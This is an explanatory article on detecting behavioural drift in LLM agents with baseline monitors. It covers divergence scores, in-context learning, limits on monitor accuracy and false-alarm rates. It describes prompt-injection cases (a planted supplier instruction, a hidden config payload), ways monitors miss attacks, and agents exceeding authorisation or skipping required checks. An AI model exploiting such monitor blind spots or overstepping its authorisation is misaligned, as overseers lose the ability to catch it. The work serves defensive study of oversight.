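# Behavioural-baseline anomaly detection for agents that adapt within an episode

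## What is a behavioural baseline, and how does an agent change within an episode?

In behavioural-baseline anomaly detection, a monitor learns a profile of a computer system's normal actions, called the behavioural baseline, and raises an alarm when later actions differ too much from it. The method's main appeal is that it needs no list of known attacks or faults, so it can detect problems that nobody foresaw.

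Security engineers developed behavioural-baseline anomaly detection for programs and their users, and researchers now apply it to AI agents. An agent here is a trained model, usually a large language model (LLM), with access to tools such as a database, a web browser or an email account. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. An episode is one continuous run of this loop, on one task or a series of tasks. During an episode, the agent accumulates a context, which is everything its next action depends on: instructions, observations, any rewards, and its own earlier actions.

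Agents are hard to monitor because their context can change how they act within an episode. A conventional program runs the same code every time, but an agent may act quite differently in the second half of an episode because of something it learned in the first, even though nobody has changed the model and nothing has gone wrong. It may also act differently because it has picked up a malicious instruction from a web page. A monitor that compares actions with a baseline registers a departure in both cases. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to agents, lists as an open question how a monitor can separate legitimate changes of goal from adversarial ones without taking away much of the agent's useful freedom.

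### From recorded actions to an alarm

An example is an agent that buys parts for a workshop. Its possible actions are looking up a supplier, asking for a quote, and placing an order. A monitor for this agent works in five steps.

1. It records each action, perhaps with its arguments (which supplier, how many parts) and the time.
2. It turns the record into features, which are numbers that summarise behaviour. The simplest are the shares of the three kinds of action.
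3. It estimates a profile from a period that the operator accepts as normal. Suppose that 75% of the agent's actions in that period were lookups, 20% quote requests and 5% orders.
4. It computes the same features for recent behaviour, say the last 40 actions, and calculates an anomaly score: a number that measures how far those actions lie from the profile.
5. It compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher.

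This outline leaves open the choices that make up most of the engineering. A lower threshold catches more trouble but raises more false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1% per 40-action window can produce far more false alarms than a rate of 1% per episode, since an episode may contain hundreds of windows. The profile can stay as it was at the start (a frozen reference) or follow the agent's recent behaviour (a rolling reference). Some detectors add up weak evidence over many steps, while others judge each window alone.

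*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026), a single-author preprint, builds a monitor of this kind for simulated agents. The monitor records how often the agent uses each tool in its first 50 actions and never updates these frequencies. Its score is a weighted sum of three parts: the divergence between current and stored frequencies (weight 0.40), the average of the risk ratings the designer assigned to the tools in advance (0.35), and the change in the depth of the agent's delegation chains (0.25). The monitor smooths this sum with a moving average, then compares it with a threshold.

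The general idea is much older than LLM agents. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) applied it to system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. They slid a short window along the trace of calls, recorded which call followed which at each distance, and stored these pairs as a database of normal behaviour. To score a new trace, they counted the pairs that were missing from the database. In their worked example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produces four mismatches out of a possible 18, a score of 22%. The normal behaviour of the mail program sendmail was so repetitive that 112 test messages, which generated over 1.5 million system calls, produced a database of only about 1,500 entries with a window of six calls.

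With that window, intrusions through sendmail produced mismatches of 0.3% to 4.2%. A forwarding loop, in which two misconfigured mail accounts bounce a message back and forth, produced 1.8%. So in the founding experiment, a harmless mistake scored six times as high as one of the attacks. Forrest and colleagues reported these numbers but left the threshold to whoever would build a working system.

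"A Sense of Self for Unix Processes" explains that its method should work because most programs have static code and make their system calls at fixed places in it, which keeps short sequences of calls consistent. The paper makes no provision for the definition of "self" to change over time. An LLM agent's weights are also fixed, but unlike static code, they do not tie particular actions to particular places in a sequence, and the method relies on that tie.

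### What the monitor measures

Action frequencies take little compute and are easy to explain to an operator, but they discard the order of actions. An agent that asks for a quote before ordering can have the same frequencies as one that asks for it afterwards. To tell these agents apart, the monitor has to track pairs of consecutive actions, as in the Unix work, or longer patterns. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for LLM agents, extracts stable units of execution from normal runs and checks whether new runs satisfy the conditions attached to those units.

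An action's arguments also carry information. Ordering ten bolts and ordering ten thousand are the same action with different arguments, as are delivering to the workshop and delivering to a private address. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) records the values of every parameter across five baseline runs, marks the parameters that matter for security, and checks them one by one for deviations in later calls. Forrest and colleagues deliberately left out arguments to see how far a simple definition would go. They also left out timing, though the gaps between actions can reveal a stuck agent or a burst of automated purchases that counts would obscure.

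Features can also be tied to particular tools or independent of them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) contains one representation of each kind. The first counts calls to each tool seen in training, so a run that uses only unfamiliar tools becomes a row of zeros. The second uses ten general properties, including run length, tool diversity, the share of actions that write or change something, and the length of the observations returned. These properties can still be measured when the toolset changes, but they don't identify which tools the agent used.

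Once the features exist, the monitor needs a measure of distance. For frequencies a common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $P$ be the baseline distribution over actions and $Q$ the recent one. Their midpoint is $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$, and

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution describes data from another. The midpoint keeps the score finite, because if the monitor compared $Q$ with $P$ directly, a single action that never occurred in the baseline would make the score infinite. With logarithms to base 2, the score runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no action in common. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies the same formula to network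 traffic and turns on a flag when the divergence exceeds a set threshold.

If the features are quantities such as run length or time between actions, the Mahalanobis distance is more natural. For a feature vector $x$, with baseline mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

The covariance matrix records how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together, so a departure counts for more in a feature that normally varies little. With one feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the mean. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) applies a one-sided version of this to text. The method measures how far the meaning of a response lies from the average of known safe responses, then divides by the normal spread.

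A third family of scores relies on prediction. The monitor trains a model on normal runs to predict the next action, and scores each actual action by its surprise,

$$e_t=-\log_2 \hat p(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the model gave to the action the agent took. Some detectors use an autoencoder instead, a network that compresses a run and tries to rebuild it; a run unlike the training data comes back with a large error. Prediction error can take order into account with no extra features, provided that the predictor learned from enough normal runs.

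All three scores measure distance from past behaviour. They don't measure whether the new behaviour is good unless the designer adds a term for that, as Fernandez did with the risk ratings.

### How an agent learns without changing its weights

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. An agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learning algorithm improves the policy by adjusting the weights $\theta$ of a neural network. The ordinary policy is written $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, where $s$ is the current state and $a$ is an action.

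Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that improve by another route. Their policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s,C),$$

where $C$ is the context, in the simplest case the history of the agent's own states, actions and rewards. After each step the context grows, in the notation of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, by the rule

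$$C_{t+1}=U\big(C_t,(s_t,a_t,r_t)\big),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $U$ simply appends the new experience. No equation here updates $\theta$. The probability of an action can still move a long way, since the same network receives a different input. If the purchasing agent faces the same request for bolts at step 5 and at step 200, it computes two different answers, one from a nearly empty history and one from a history full of suppliers who did or didn't reply.

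Zhang and colleagues point out that the policy is stationary (it does not change over time) if the context counts as part of the state. An observer with access to $s$, $C$ and $\theta$ would see one unchanging rule. A monitor that records only actions averages over the context, so the agent's behaviour appears to shift. Much of the difficulty with baselines comes from this difference in what the observer and the monitor condition on.

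The idea goes back to work on recurrent networks in 2016, but the early agents did well mainly on tasks similar to those they were trained on. Moeini and colleagues treat Algorithm Distillation as the turning point. Laskin and colleagues introduced it in 2022, in the same work that gave in-context reinforcement learning its name. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) describes the training. Researchers run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and keep its whole learning history on each one. They then train a sequence model to predict each action from everything that came before it in the history. Because performance improves over each history, a model that continues the sequence well has to continue the improvement too.

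Laskin and colleagues tested the result on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. The best options in the test were the opposite of those rewarded in training, so a network that had only memorised the good options would have failed. Performance improved as the context filled, even though the weights were frozen. Papers in this field usually count each attempt at a task as an episode and keep the context across several episodes. For a monitor, the relevant unit is the whole period over which the context persists, so an "episode" in this wider sense may contain many attempts.

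It is less clear that LLM agents do the same thing. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that LLMs are in-context reinforcement learners. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim by giving models a record of their earlier attempts with the scores flipped, randomised or removed. The models improved almost as much as they did with correct scores. In a stricter test with a fixed set of past attempts, 14 of 360 pairs of task and model showed an improvement that depended on correct rewards; 133 improved regardless of the rewards, and 213 did not improve. Showing a model its past attempts raised the share of its outputs that repeated one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%, and repetition rose more for the worst attempt than for the best. The models were small or mid-sized, and the experiments used only raw histories, without the written summaries and reflections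 that many agents keep, so the result may not carry over to larger systems. Still, it suggests that an agent's behaviour may move towards whatever fills its context, rather than towards reward, as the episode goes on.

In-context adaptation is a safer name for what LLM agents do, which is to change their behaviour when their context changes while their weights stay fixed. The change can be large. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. Its average success rate rose from 28.8% with no memory of earlier attempts to 49.4% with the best policy for keeping past attempts in context. The adapted agent also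 made fewer lookups and finished its attempts sooner, which is consistent with it already being familiar with its environment.

### A purchasing agent that improves

The workshop's agent can go through the same process. At the start of the episode it does not know which suppliers answer, so it explores. Its actions are 75% lookups, 20% quote requests and 5% orders, and the monitor takes this period as its baseline. Once the context contains enough replies and silences to show which suppliers respond, the agent searches less and writes to those suppliers directly. Its actions are now 15% lookups, 75% quote requests and 10% orders, so it places an order every 10 actions on average instead of every 20. If the workshop wanted the parts, this is the kind of change its owner hoped for.

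The divergence works out as follows.

| Action | Baseline $P$ | After learning $Q$ | Midpoint $M$ | Contribution to the score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.450 | 0.157 |
| Quote request | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.122 |
| Order | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.286 |

The rows add up to 0.285 because of rounding. For the lookups, the first half of the formula gives $\tfrac12\times 0.75\times\log_2(0.75/0.45)=0.276$ and the second gives $\tfrac12\times 0.15\times\log_2(0.15/0.45)=-0.119$, so their sum is 0.157.

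If the agent had not changed and its actions were independent draws from the baseline, a window of 40 actions would score about 0.009 bits on average by chance. The improvement scores 0.286 bits, about thirty times as much. Under the same assumptions, the Mahalanobis distance of the new shares is about 9.0, while an unchanged agent would exceed 3.0 in roughly one window out of a hundred. For a predictor that uses only the baseline frequencies, the average surprisal per action more than doubles, from 0.99 bits to 2.24. Real actions are not independent, so real noise would be larger, but hardly by enough to hide a change of this size.

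Raising the threshold above 0.286 bits would stop the detector from flagging the useful improvement, but it would also miss an agent that starts ordering far more often. Suppose orders rise from 5% to 40% of the agent's actions, while lookups fall to 40% and quote requests stay at 20%. The agent now spends the workshop's money eight times as often per action, yet its divergence from the baseline is 0.151 bits, about half the score of the useful improvement. This can happen because the formula weighs all actions alike, although only orders cost money. The table shows that the doubling of orders supplied 0.006 of the useful improvement's 0.286 bits, and that most of the score came from the agent having stopped looking things up.

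The percentages come from Fernandez's simulation, where tool use moves from 75% safe, 20% boundary and 5% risky actions to 15%, 75% and 10%. Fernandez calls this scenario "tool drift" and counts detecting it as a success for the monitor. The purchasing agent produces the same numbers by learning which suppliers answer their email. The simulated change is bad because of the labels the designer gave the tools, and the divergence is calculated without those labels.

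### Weights, environment and context

A shift from 75/20/5 to 15/75/10 can have several causes. The model provider may have installed a new version, in which case the weights changed and the old baseline describes a different agent. The environment may have changed. For example, if the supplier directory goes offline, lookups fail and a sensible agent switches to quote requests. Or the model and the suppliers may be unchanged, and only the context differs because the agent has seen more of the suppliers.

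Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, similarly distinguish the model that decides, the process that selects what goes into its context, and the sequence of environments in which it acts. In their formulas, gradient learning replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L$, where $\mathcal L$ is the loss on recent experience and $\alpha$ is the step size, while in-context learning leaves $\theta$ alone and changes only the context $C$. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) notes that an improvement that exists only in the context disappears when the observations behind it drop out of the window. The purchasing agent could lose the record of which suppliers answer, return to 75% lookups halfway through the afternoon and set off a second alarm, again without any fault or attack.

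In practice, these sources of change overlap. An agent learns about its environment only through observations, which enter the context, so a change in the suppliers affects the agent's behaviour by changing $C$. If the agent has learned that a supplier replies and the supplier then goes out of business, the evidence still in the context becomes misleading. Run and Ding call an item of context valid if using it improves decisions under present conditions, regardless of its age. Adaptation can also go wrong without any change in the environment. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained by Algorithm Distillation sometimes had sharp drops in reward during a test.

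An operator who controls the agent can separate some of these causes by running the same weights with an empty context in the same environment. If the context caused the change, the exploring behaviour should return. If the new behaviour persists, the cause is probably in the weights or the environment. This test helps locate the source of a change but does not show whether the change is desirable.

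### Legitimate adaptation and dangerous drift

Legitimate adaptation is in-context adaptation that serves the authorised task and stays within its limits. Dangerous drift is a change in behaviour that departs from the authorised task or raises the risk of harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Both definitions depend on the agent's task and the effects of its actions rather than on the baseline, so a large departure from past behaviour could be either.

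A distance of zero does not show that an agent is behaving properly. For example, an agent might keep its action shares at 75/20/5 but start sending its orders to a firm outside the approved list because of an instruction on a web page. The divergence would still be zero because the frequencies have not changed. Current work on agents mostly distinguishes how much behaviour has changed from whether the behaviour is acceptable. *MCPShield* (2026), which watches for changes in the servers that supply agents with tools, instructs its evaluating model that new domains or a different number of tools can be benign. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) judges an agent's actions by the purpose for which an organisation deployed it. Similarly, Run and Ding accept that an agent has adapted only if its actions change with the context and the new actions do better at the task that the context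 implies.

The two definitions do not cover every case. An agent that grows slower and more repetitive while it stays on its task and within its limits is neither adapting usefully nor, in most settings, a danger. Changes that bring both a benefit and a risk are harder to classify, and they may be common. Mirtaheri and colleagues' adapted agents succeeded far more often and made fewer lookups, but they also frequently skipped the inspection and verification that the task called for. In the workshop, this would be an agent that remembers last week's price and orders without asking for a new one. If the owner's instructions require a fresh price before every order, the agent has left its limits, even if the price has not changed. If the instructions don't mention it, nothing in the log determines whether the shortcut is acceptable, and someone has to decide how much unchecked spending to accept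 in exchange for the time saved.

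## Can actions alone show whether a change is adaptation or dangerous drift?

Suppose the workshop's usual supplier raises the price of bolts. The purchasing agent looks up the supplier, sees the new price, looks up a second firm, asks it for a quote and orders 200 bolts there. In another episode the price has not changed, but someone at the second firm has planted a line on a web page about the usual supplier, telling automated buyers to switch. The agent reads that line when it looks up the supplier, and its actions are the same as in the first episode.

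The agent's action log has the same four entries, with the same arguments, for both episodes. The first episode is legitimate adaptation, because the agent responded to a real price. The second is dangerous drift, because an outsider chose the workshop's supplier through an attack known as indirect prompt injection. A monitor that reads only the log has to give both episodes the same verdict, whatever method it uses. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what influenced an agent, describes the same gap in ordinary logs, which can record that an agent opened a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page or from the user.

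Actions alone cannot always distinguish adaptation from dangerous drift. The more the action records from the two kinds of episode overlap, the less often we can use them to tell the two apart.

### The limit on any monitor

Let $P$ be the distribution of action records from legitimate episodes, and $Q$ the distribution from dangerous episodes. These are distributions over whole records, whereas the letters in the divergence formula stood for shares of single actions. Any monitor can be described by the set $A$ of records that trigger its alarm. Its false-alarm rate per episode is $P(A)$ and its detection rate is $Q(A)$.

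The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest gap in probability that any set of records can show:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,\lvert Q(A)-P(A)\rvert=\tfrac12\sum_x\lvert Q(x)-P(x)\rvert .$$

It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no record in common. The limit follows in one line:

$$Q(A)=P(A)+\big[Q(A)-P(A)\big]\le P(A)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

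The detection rate therefore cannot exceed the false-alarm rate plus the distance. The same limit holds for a monitor that makes some of its decisions at random, because it is an average of monitors that don't. With a distance of 0.10 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, detection is at most 15%. Flagging 5% of episodes at random would already catch 5%, so even the best possible algorithm can gain at most ten percentage points. The likelihood-ratio test that flags a record if it is more probable under $Q$ than under $P$ reaches the limit at its own false-alarm rate. At other false-alarm rates, even the best test may fall short.

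This formula does not include the baseline. Legitimate and dangerous episodes can both be far from the baseline but close to each other, so anomaly scores can be large even when the total variation distance between them is near zero.

Researchers have argued over the same limit in detecting AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used it to bound the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). If the distance between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.10, the bound is about 0.6, and an adversary can shrink the distance by imitating human writing. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has many samples from the same source. If the samples are independent and the distance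 for a single sample is not zero, the distance between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. The number needed for detection grows roughly with the inverse square of the single-sample distance.

This reply gives some hope for agents, since an episode contains many actions. But these actions depend on each other, and an injected instruction may change only one order, in which case the other hundred actions add no evidence. More data of the same kind would not help with the two bolt episodes. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) looks for groups of agents that split a reconnaissance job so that each one seems harmless. It lists three remaining options for the defender when the observable records are identical: bring in further context such as stronger authorisation, reveal less to whoever is asking, or accept the loss.

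Further context works because it changes the record. If the log also held the text of every page the agent read, the two bolt episodes would no longer look the same. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, makes this precise for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous records that a monitor blocks and the share of clean records that it approves. Its ceiling is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$, or 55% for a distance of 0.10. A monitor that can use only some features of the record has a ceiling of

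$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H},$$

where $\mathrm{TV}_{\mathcal H}$ is the largest gap over the sets of records that this monitor is able to single out. Since there are fewer such sets, the ceiling can only be lower or equal. A monitor that counts actions can never have a higher ceiling than one that also reads their order and arguments.

Monitors can also score well below the best accuracy the records allow. In Xu's test, an assistant serving several customers stated a personal detail, and the monitor had to decide whether it belonged to someone else. When the leaked value was as plausible as the right one, the two cases were statistically identical by design, so no monitor could beat 50%, and nine language models scored about that. When the leak was a visible mismatch, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100% but the models averaged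 60.9%. In a follow-up, an instruction that named what to check raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may use more of the available information. Still, a poor result from one monitor does not prove that the records lack the information.

The 0.10 in the example is invented. Measuring the distance for a real agent would take large samples of both kinds of episode, and dangerous ones are hard to collect. Some indirect evidence suggests that the overlap can be large, because agents that exceed their authorisation can still appear to be doing useful work. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 600 runs in which agents had done this with no attacker involved. Three language models judged whether the first unauthorised action in each run advanced the task, and by majority vote 97.4% of these actions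 did.

The judges gave the same label in 92.4% of cases, but Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.045. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every label is the same, so the low value doesn't show that the judges were wrong. However, it means there is little evidence that they could pick out the exceptions.

### Most alarms can be false even when the monitor is good

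Suppose an operator runs 10,000 episodes, of which 10 are dangerous. The monitor detects 80% of dangerous episodes and has a false-alarm rate of 5% per episode. It raises 8 true alarms and about 500 false ones (5% of 9,990). In general, if a share $b$ of episodes is dangerous, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d+(1-b)f}.$$

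Here it comes to 1.6%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to computer security. He imagined a small site with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusive record, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true, and he expected that the security officer would soon stop looking. He acknowledged that his numbers were assumptions, but the arithmetic applies to anything rare. He also warned designers against any rule with even a remote chance of firing on harmless activity, including activity unknown when they wrote the rule. An agent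 that learns will routinely produce harmless activity that the designers did not know about.

The total variation limit makes this worse, because lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the highest detection rate the monitor can achieve. With a total variation distance of 0.10 and a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, the monitor can detect at most just over 10% of dangerous episodes. If there were ten dangerous episodes, the operator would see about eight false alarms and one true alarm, and would miss the other nine dangerous episodes.

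Evidence from LLM agents fits the calculation. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes a monitor for airline and retail customer-service agents, designed to find runs that failed without an error message. It learns only from trusted successful runs and scores each new run by its distance from them. Naagarajan and Streif set the threshold so that the monitor flags 10% of good runs. At that rate, if 1% of runs fail, only about 9% of alarms would be real failures, even if the monitor caught every failure. They report that precision stays low when failures are rare, and they recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person should review first.

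In their comparison of signals, distance measured on the model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.787, against 0.551 for distance measured on outward behaviour, in the form of the run's text. Transcript length scored 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, but 0.456 on retail tasks, where failing runs were slightly shorter. A rule learned on airline tasks that treats long runs as a sign of failure would therefore do slightly worse than chance on retail tasks.

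All these rates depend on whether the operator counts tool calls or episodes. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor looks for the moment when an agent gives in and leaks information, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per tool call. If false alarms were independent, about 69% of episodes would contain at least one. The actual figure was 59%, because false alarms cluster in the same episodes. That rate may be tolerable if an alarm sends one call to a reviewer, but it would be far too high if an alarm stopped the agent.

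### A favourable case: fixed workflows

The strongest results for behavioural baselines come from agents whose work follows a fixed pattern. *TraceAegis* reads the order of tool calls, and the inputs and outputs of each call, from a network gateway. It builds its profile in three stages.

1. From normal runs, it assigns each tool to a level. Tools on neighbouring levels follow one another, and tools on the same level can swap places. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety may go to orthopaedics first or psychiatry first, and both orders are normal.
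2. It splits each run into short paths through these levels, one for each purpose, so that the orthopaedics visit and the psychiatry visit become separate units.
3. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred. For example, knee pain or arm pain precedes a referral to orthopaedics.

A new run fails TraceAegis's structural check if it contains a unit that the profile lacks. If the run passes, a language model checks whether the conditions hold. These conditions depend on arguments and on what the tools returned, so TraceAegis uses more than the sequence of actions.

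The test data came from two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinics and one that files procurement requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs each. Half of the abnormal runs followed a path absent from the normal data. The other half followed a familiar path for the wrong reason, such as referring a patient to psychiatry for back pain. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis detected 96.3% of abnormal runs at the clinic and 93.3% in procurement, compared with 77.7% and 75.7% for the same model without the profile. On the clinic data, removing the levels cut the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 0.965 to 0.756, so most of the benefit came from splitting runs into units.

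The reported precision and accuracy imply that the test set had about 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs per agent, and that the two best models raised false alarms on 3% to 8% of normal runs. If only 1 in 1,000 runs were abnormal, rather than half, the best of these results would produce about 10 true alarms and 330 false ones in 10,000 runs.

In a further test, a company's internal attack team targeted an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such attacks (94.3%). The attacks reordered a five-stage workflow that the agent was supposed to follow every time, which is the situation that suits the method best.

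Neither test included legitimate adaptation. The normal runs are valid requests that receive the expected responses on a set workflow, and the runs with unfamiliar paths are all malicious, so a detector that treated every new path as malicious would not be penalised. A new path can also be harmless. For example, the clinic agent normally begins by fetching the list of valid symptom keywords. After the first patient, the list is in its context, so a sensible agent might skip that call for the second patient and go straight to the recommendation. The profile would contain no unit that starts there, so TraceAegis would presumably flag the run. Mirtaheri and colleagues' adapted agents took similar shortcuts, some harmless and some not. TraceAegis's detection rates are good evidence that a profile can detect malicious runs in a fixed workflow, but they don't measure the false-alarm rate for an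 agent that learns.

### Profiles and a task-based audit on the same sessions

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares behavioural profiles with a check against the task itself. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model uses the user's request and the tool catalogue to write a plan. The plan lists the tools the task needs, the argument values the request fixes (such as a named recipient) and any steps that must come first. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan. In one example, a user asks who is invited to an event and wants a summary, but the event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker. The plan covers only calendar and contact lookups, so the audit blocks the email.

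To compare this audit with profiles, Shavit used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions. Its runs are only three to five calls long, so he joined them into sessions of 20 to 30 tasks, about 51 calls on average. He created twelve synthetic principals (a principal is the person for whom the agent acts). Each had their own mixture of email, calendar, file and other tasks, and their own timing. Into these sessions he introduced three kinds of change:

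- In a takeover, all tasks after a certain point come from the principal with the most different mixture.
- In gradual drift, tasks from that other mixture become more and more likely from 40% of the way through the session.
- With injected calls, one or two tasks are replaced by runs with a planted instruction, and only the malicious calls count as positives.

Over a sliding window of 20 events, the profiles recorded how often each tool was called, how varied its arguments were and the gaps between calls. The anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance from normal behaviour, which one version estimated from the current session as it went along and the other from the same principal's earlier sessions. The table gives the share of changed events that each method detected at a false-alarm rate of 5% per event.

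| Method | Takeover | Gradual drift | Injected calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-based audit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |
| Profile from the current session | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Profile from earlier sessions | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Profile from earlier sessions, with the audit's scores added | 19.5% | 9.1% | 12.1% |

The audit detected injected calls far better than any profile did. One malicious email barely changes the statistics of a 20-event window, but it is easy to spot when checked against a plan that doesn't call for sending email. Adding the audit's scores to the profile made it slightly better at detecting injected calls but worse at the other two tasks.

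Practitioners also seem to prefer judging actions against a task. In 14 expert interviews for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), the favoured warning signs were an AI system doing far more than its task requires and sophistication out of proportion to its goal. Bollinger and colleagues rated unusual timing as a weak sign because it is easy to mimic. Nobody has validated these judgements against confirmed incidents.

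The audit also raised many false alarms. On 76 test tasks without any attack, the version in the table, which checks tools and arguments but not order, flagged 33% of tasks at least once. The full audit cut the success rate of attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged 40% of the tasks without attacks. Many flags arose because the agent needed something the plan had left out, and at least 15% of the harmless tasks required an unlisted tool. This is another form of the adaptation problem, since a plan written before the agent has seen anything can't include what it learns during the task.

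Shavit exempted calls that only read the user's own data, which lowered the share of ordinary tasks flagged to 25% for the version without order checks. Having a second model review the remaining flags lowered it to 21%, though this was tested on a single set of plans.

The security figures also describe an old agent. They come from replaying logs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, on the assumption that a blocked agent does not look for another way to carry out the attack. Shavit tried a live test with GPT-5.2, but the agent ignored the planted instruction in all 20 runs, although the text reached it every time. With no successful attacks to prevent, he did not run the audit, so the 76% is unconfirmed on a current model. Zero out of 20 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 14%, and the pilot used only one standard attack, so newer agents may still be vulnerable to better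 ones.

The audit detected gradual drift no better than chance. Its detection rate was 5.0% at a 5% false-alarm rate, the same as random flagging would achieve, and its AUROC was 0.48. This is because the model writes a plan for each request, whoever makes it, and the agent's calls then fit that plan. The audit has no standing description of what the principal usually does or is allowed to do.

A profile describes the agent's usual behaviour, and Fernandez gives a simulated example of what this can add. In a run of 300 steps, the agent's mix of actions changed greatly between the first 50 steps and the last 50, but it never used a forbidden action or exceeded the delegation limit. Comparing action frequencies can therefore separate the two segments, while rules that check only for those two violations cannot. Fernandez concludes that no rule-based system could separate them. That is too broad,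 because a quota on risky actions is also a rule and could have caught the change.

In Shavit's sessions, the profiles had only a small advantage on drift, with 13% to 15% detection. By the limit above, 14.9% detection with 5% false alarms implies a total variation distance of at least 0.099 between ordinary and drifting events. The distance could be larger, so a richer profile might do better, as Shavit acknowledges. In shorter sessions of about 20 calls, the profile built from the current session could score only 10% of events because it must first collect 20, and its AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57. In the longer sessions, it could score 61% of events. With a 5% false-alarm rate per event, independent alarms would occur in 93% of acceptable 51-call sessions. Overlapping windows make alarms cluster, so the real share would be lower, but probably still too high for an operator to stop the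 agent at every alarm.

Shavit uses "drift" to mean ordinary, harmless tasks that suit a different principal. The agent's calls would look much the same if the original user switched from email to calendar work, but the benchmark's acceptable sessions include no such deliberate shifts. The 13% to 15% therefore measures how often a profile detects that the work has changed. The benchmark does not measure how often a profile would also flag a user's own change of plan or something useful the agent had learned.

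## How do concept-drift detectors work, and do they suit an adapting agent?

The profiles in Shavit's sessions reacted weakly when the mixture of work changed. Researchers who study data streams have more refined tools for detecting such changes, which they call concept drift. The term covers changes over time in the distribution that generates the data, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, a model that forecasts electricity prices may lose accuracy when the market expands, and a drift detector should alert its operator when this happens.

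The simplest concept-drift detectors store only a few numbers and add up weak evidence over many steps. Their designers can also calculate their false-alarm rate, but the calculation relies on assumptions about the data stream, and an agent that learns from its context violates most of them.

### Inputs, outcomes and the shape of a change

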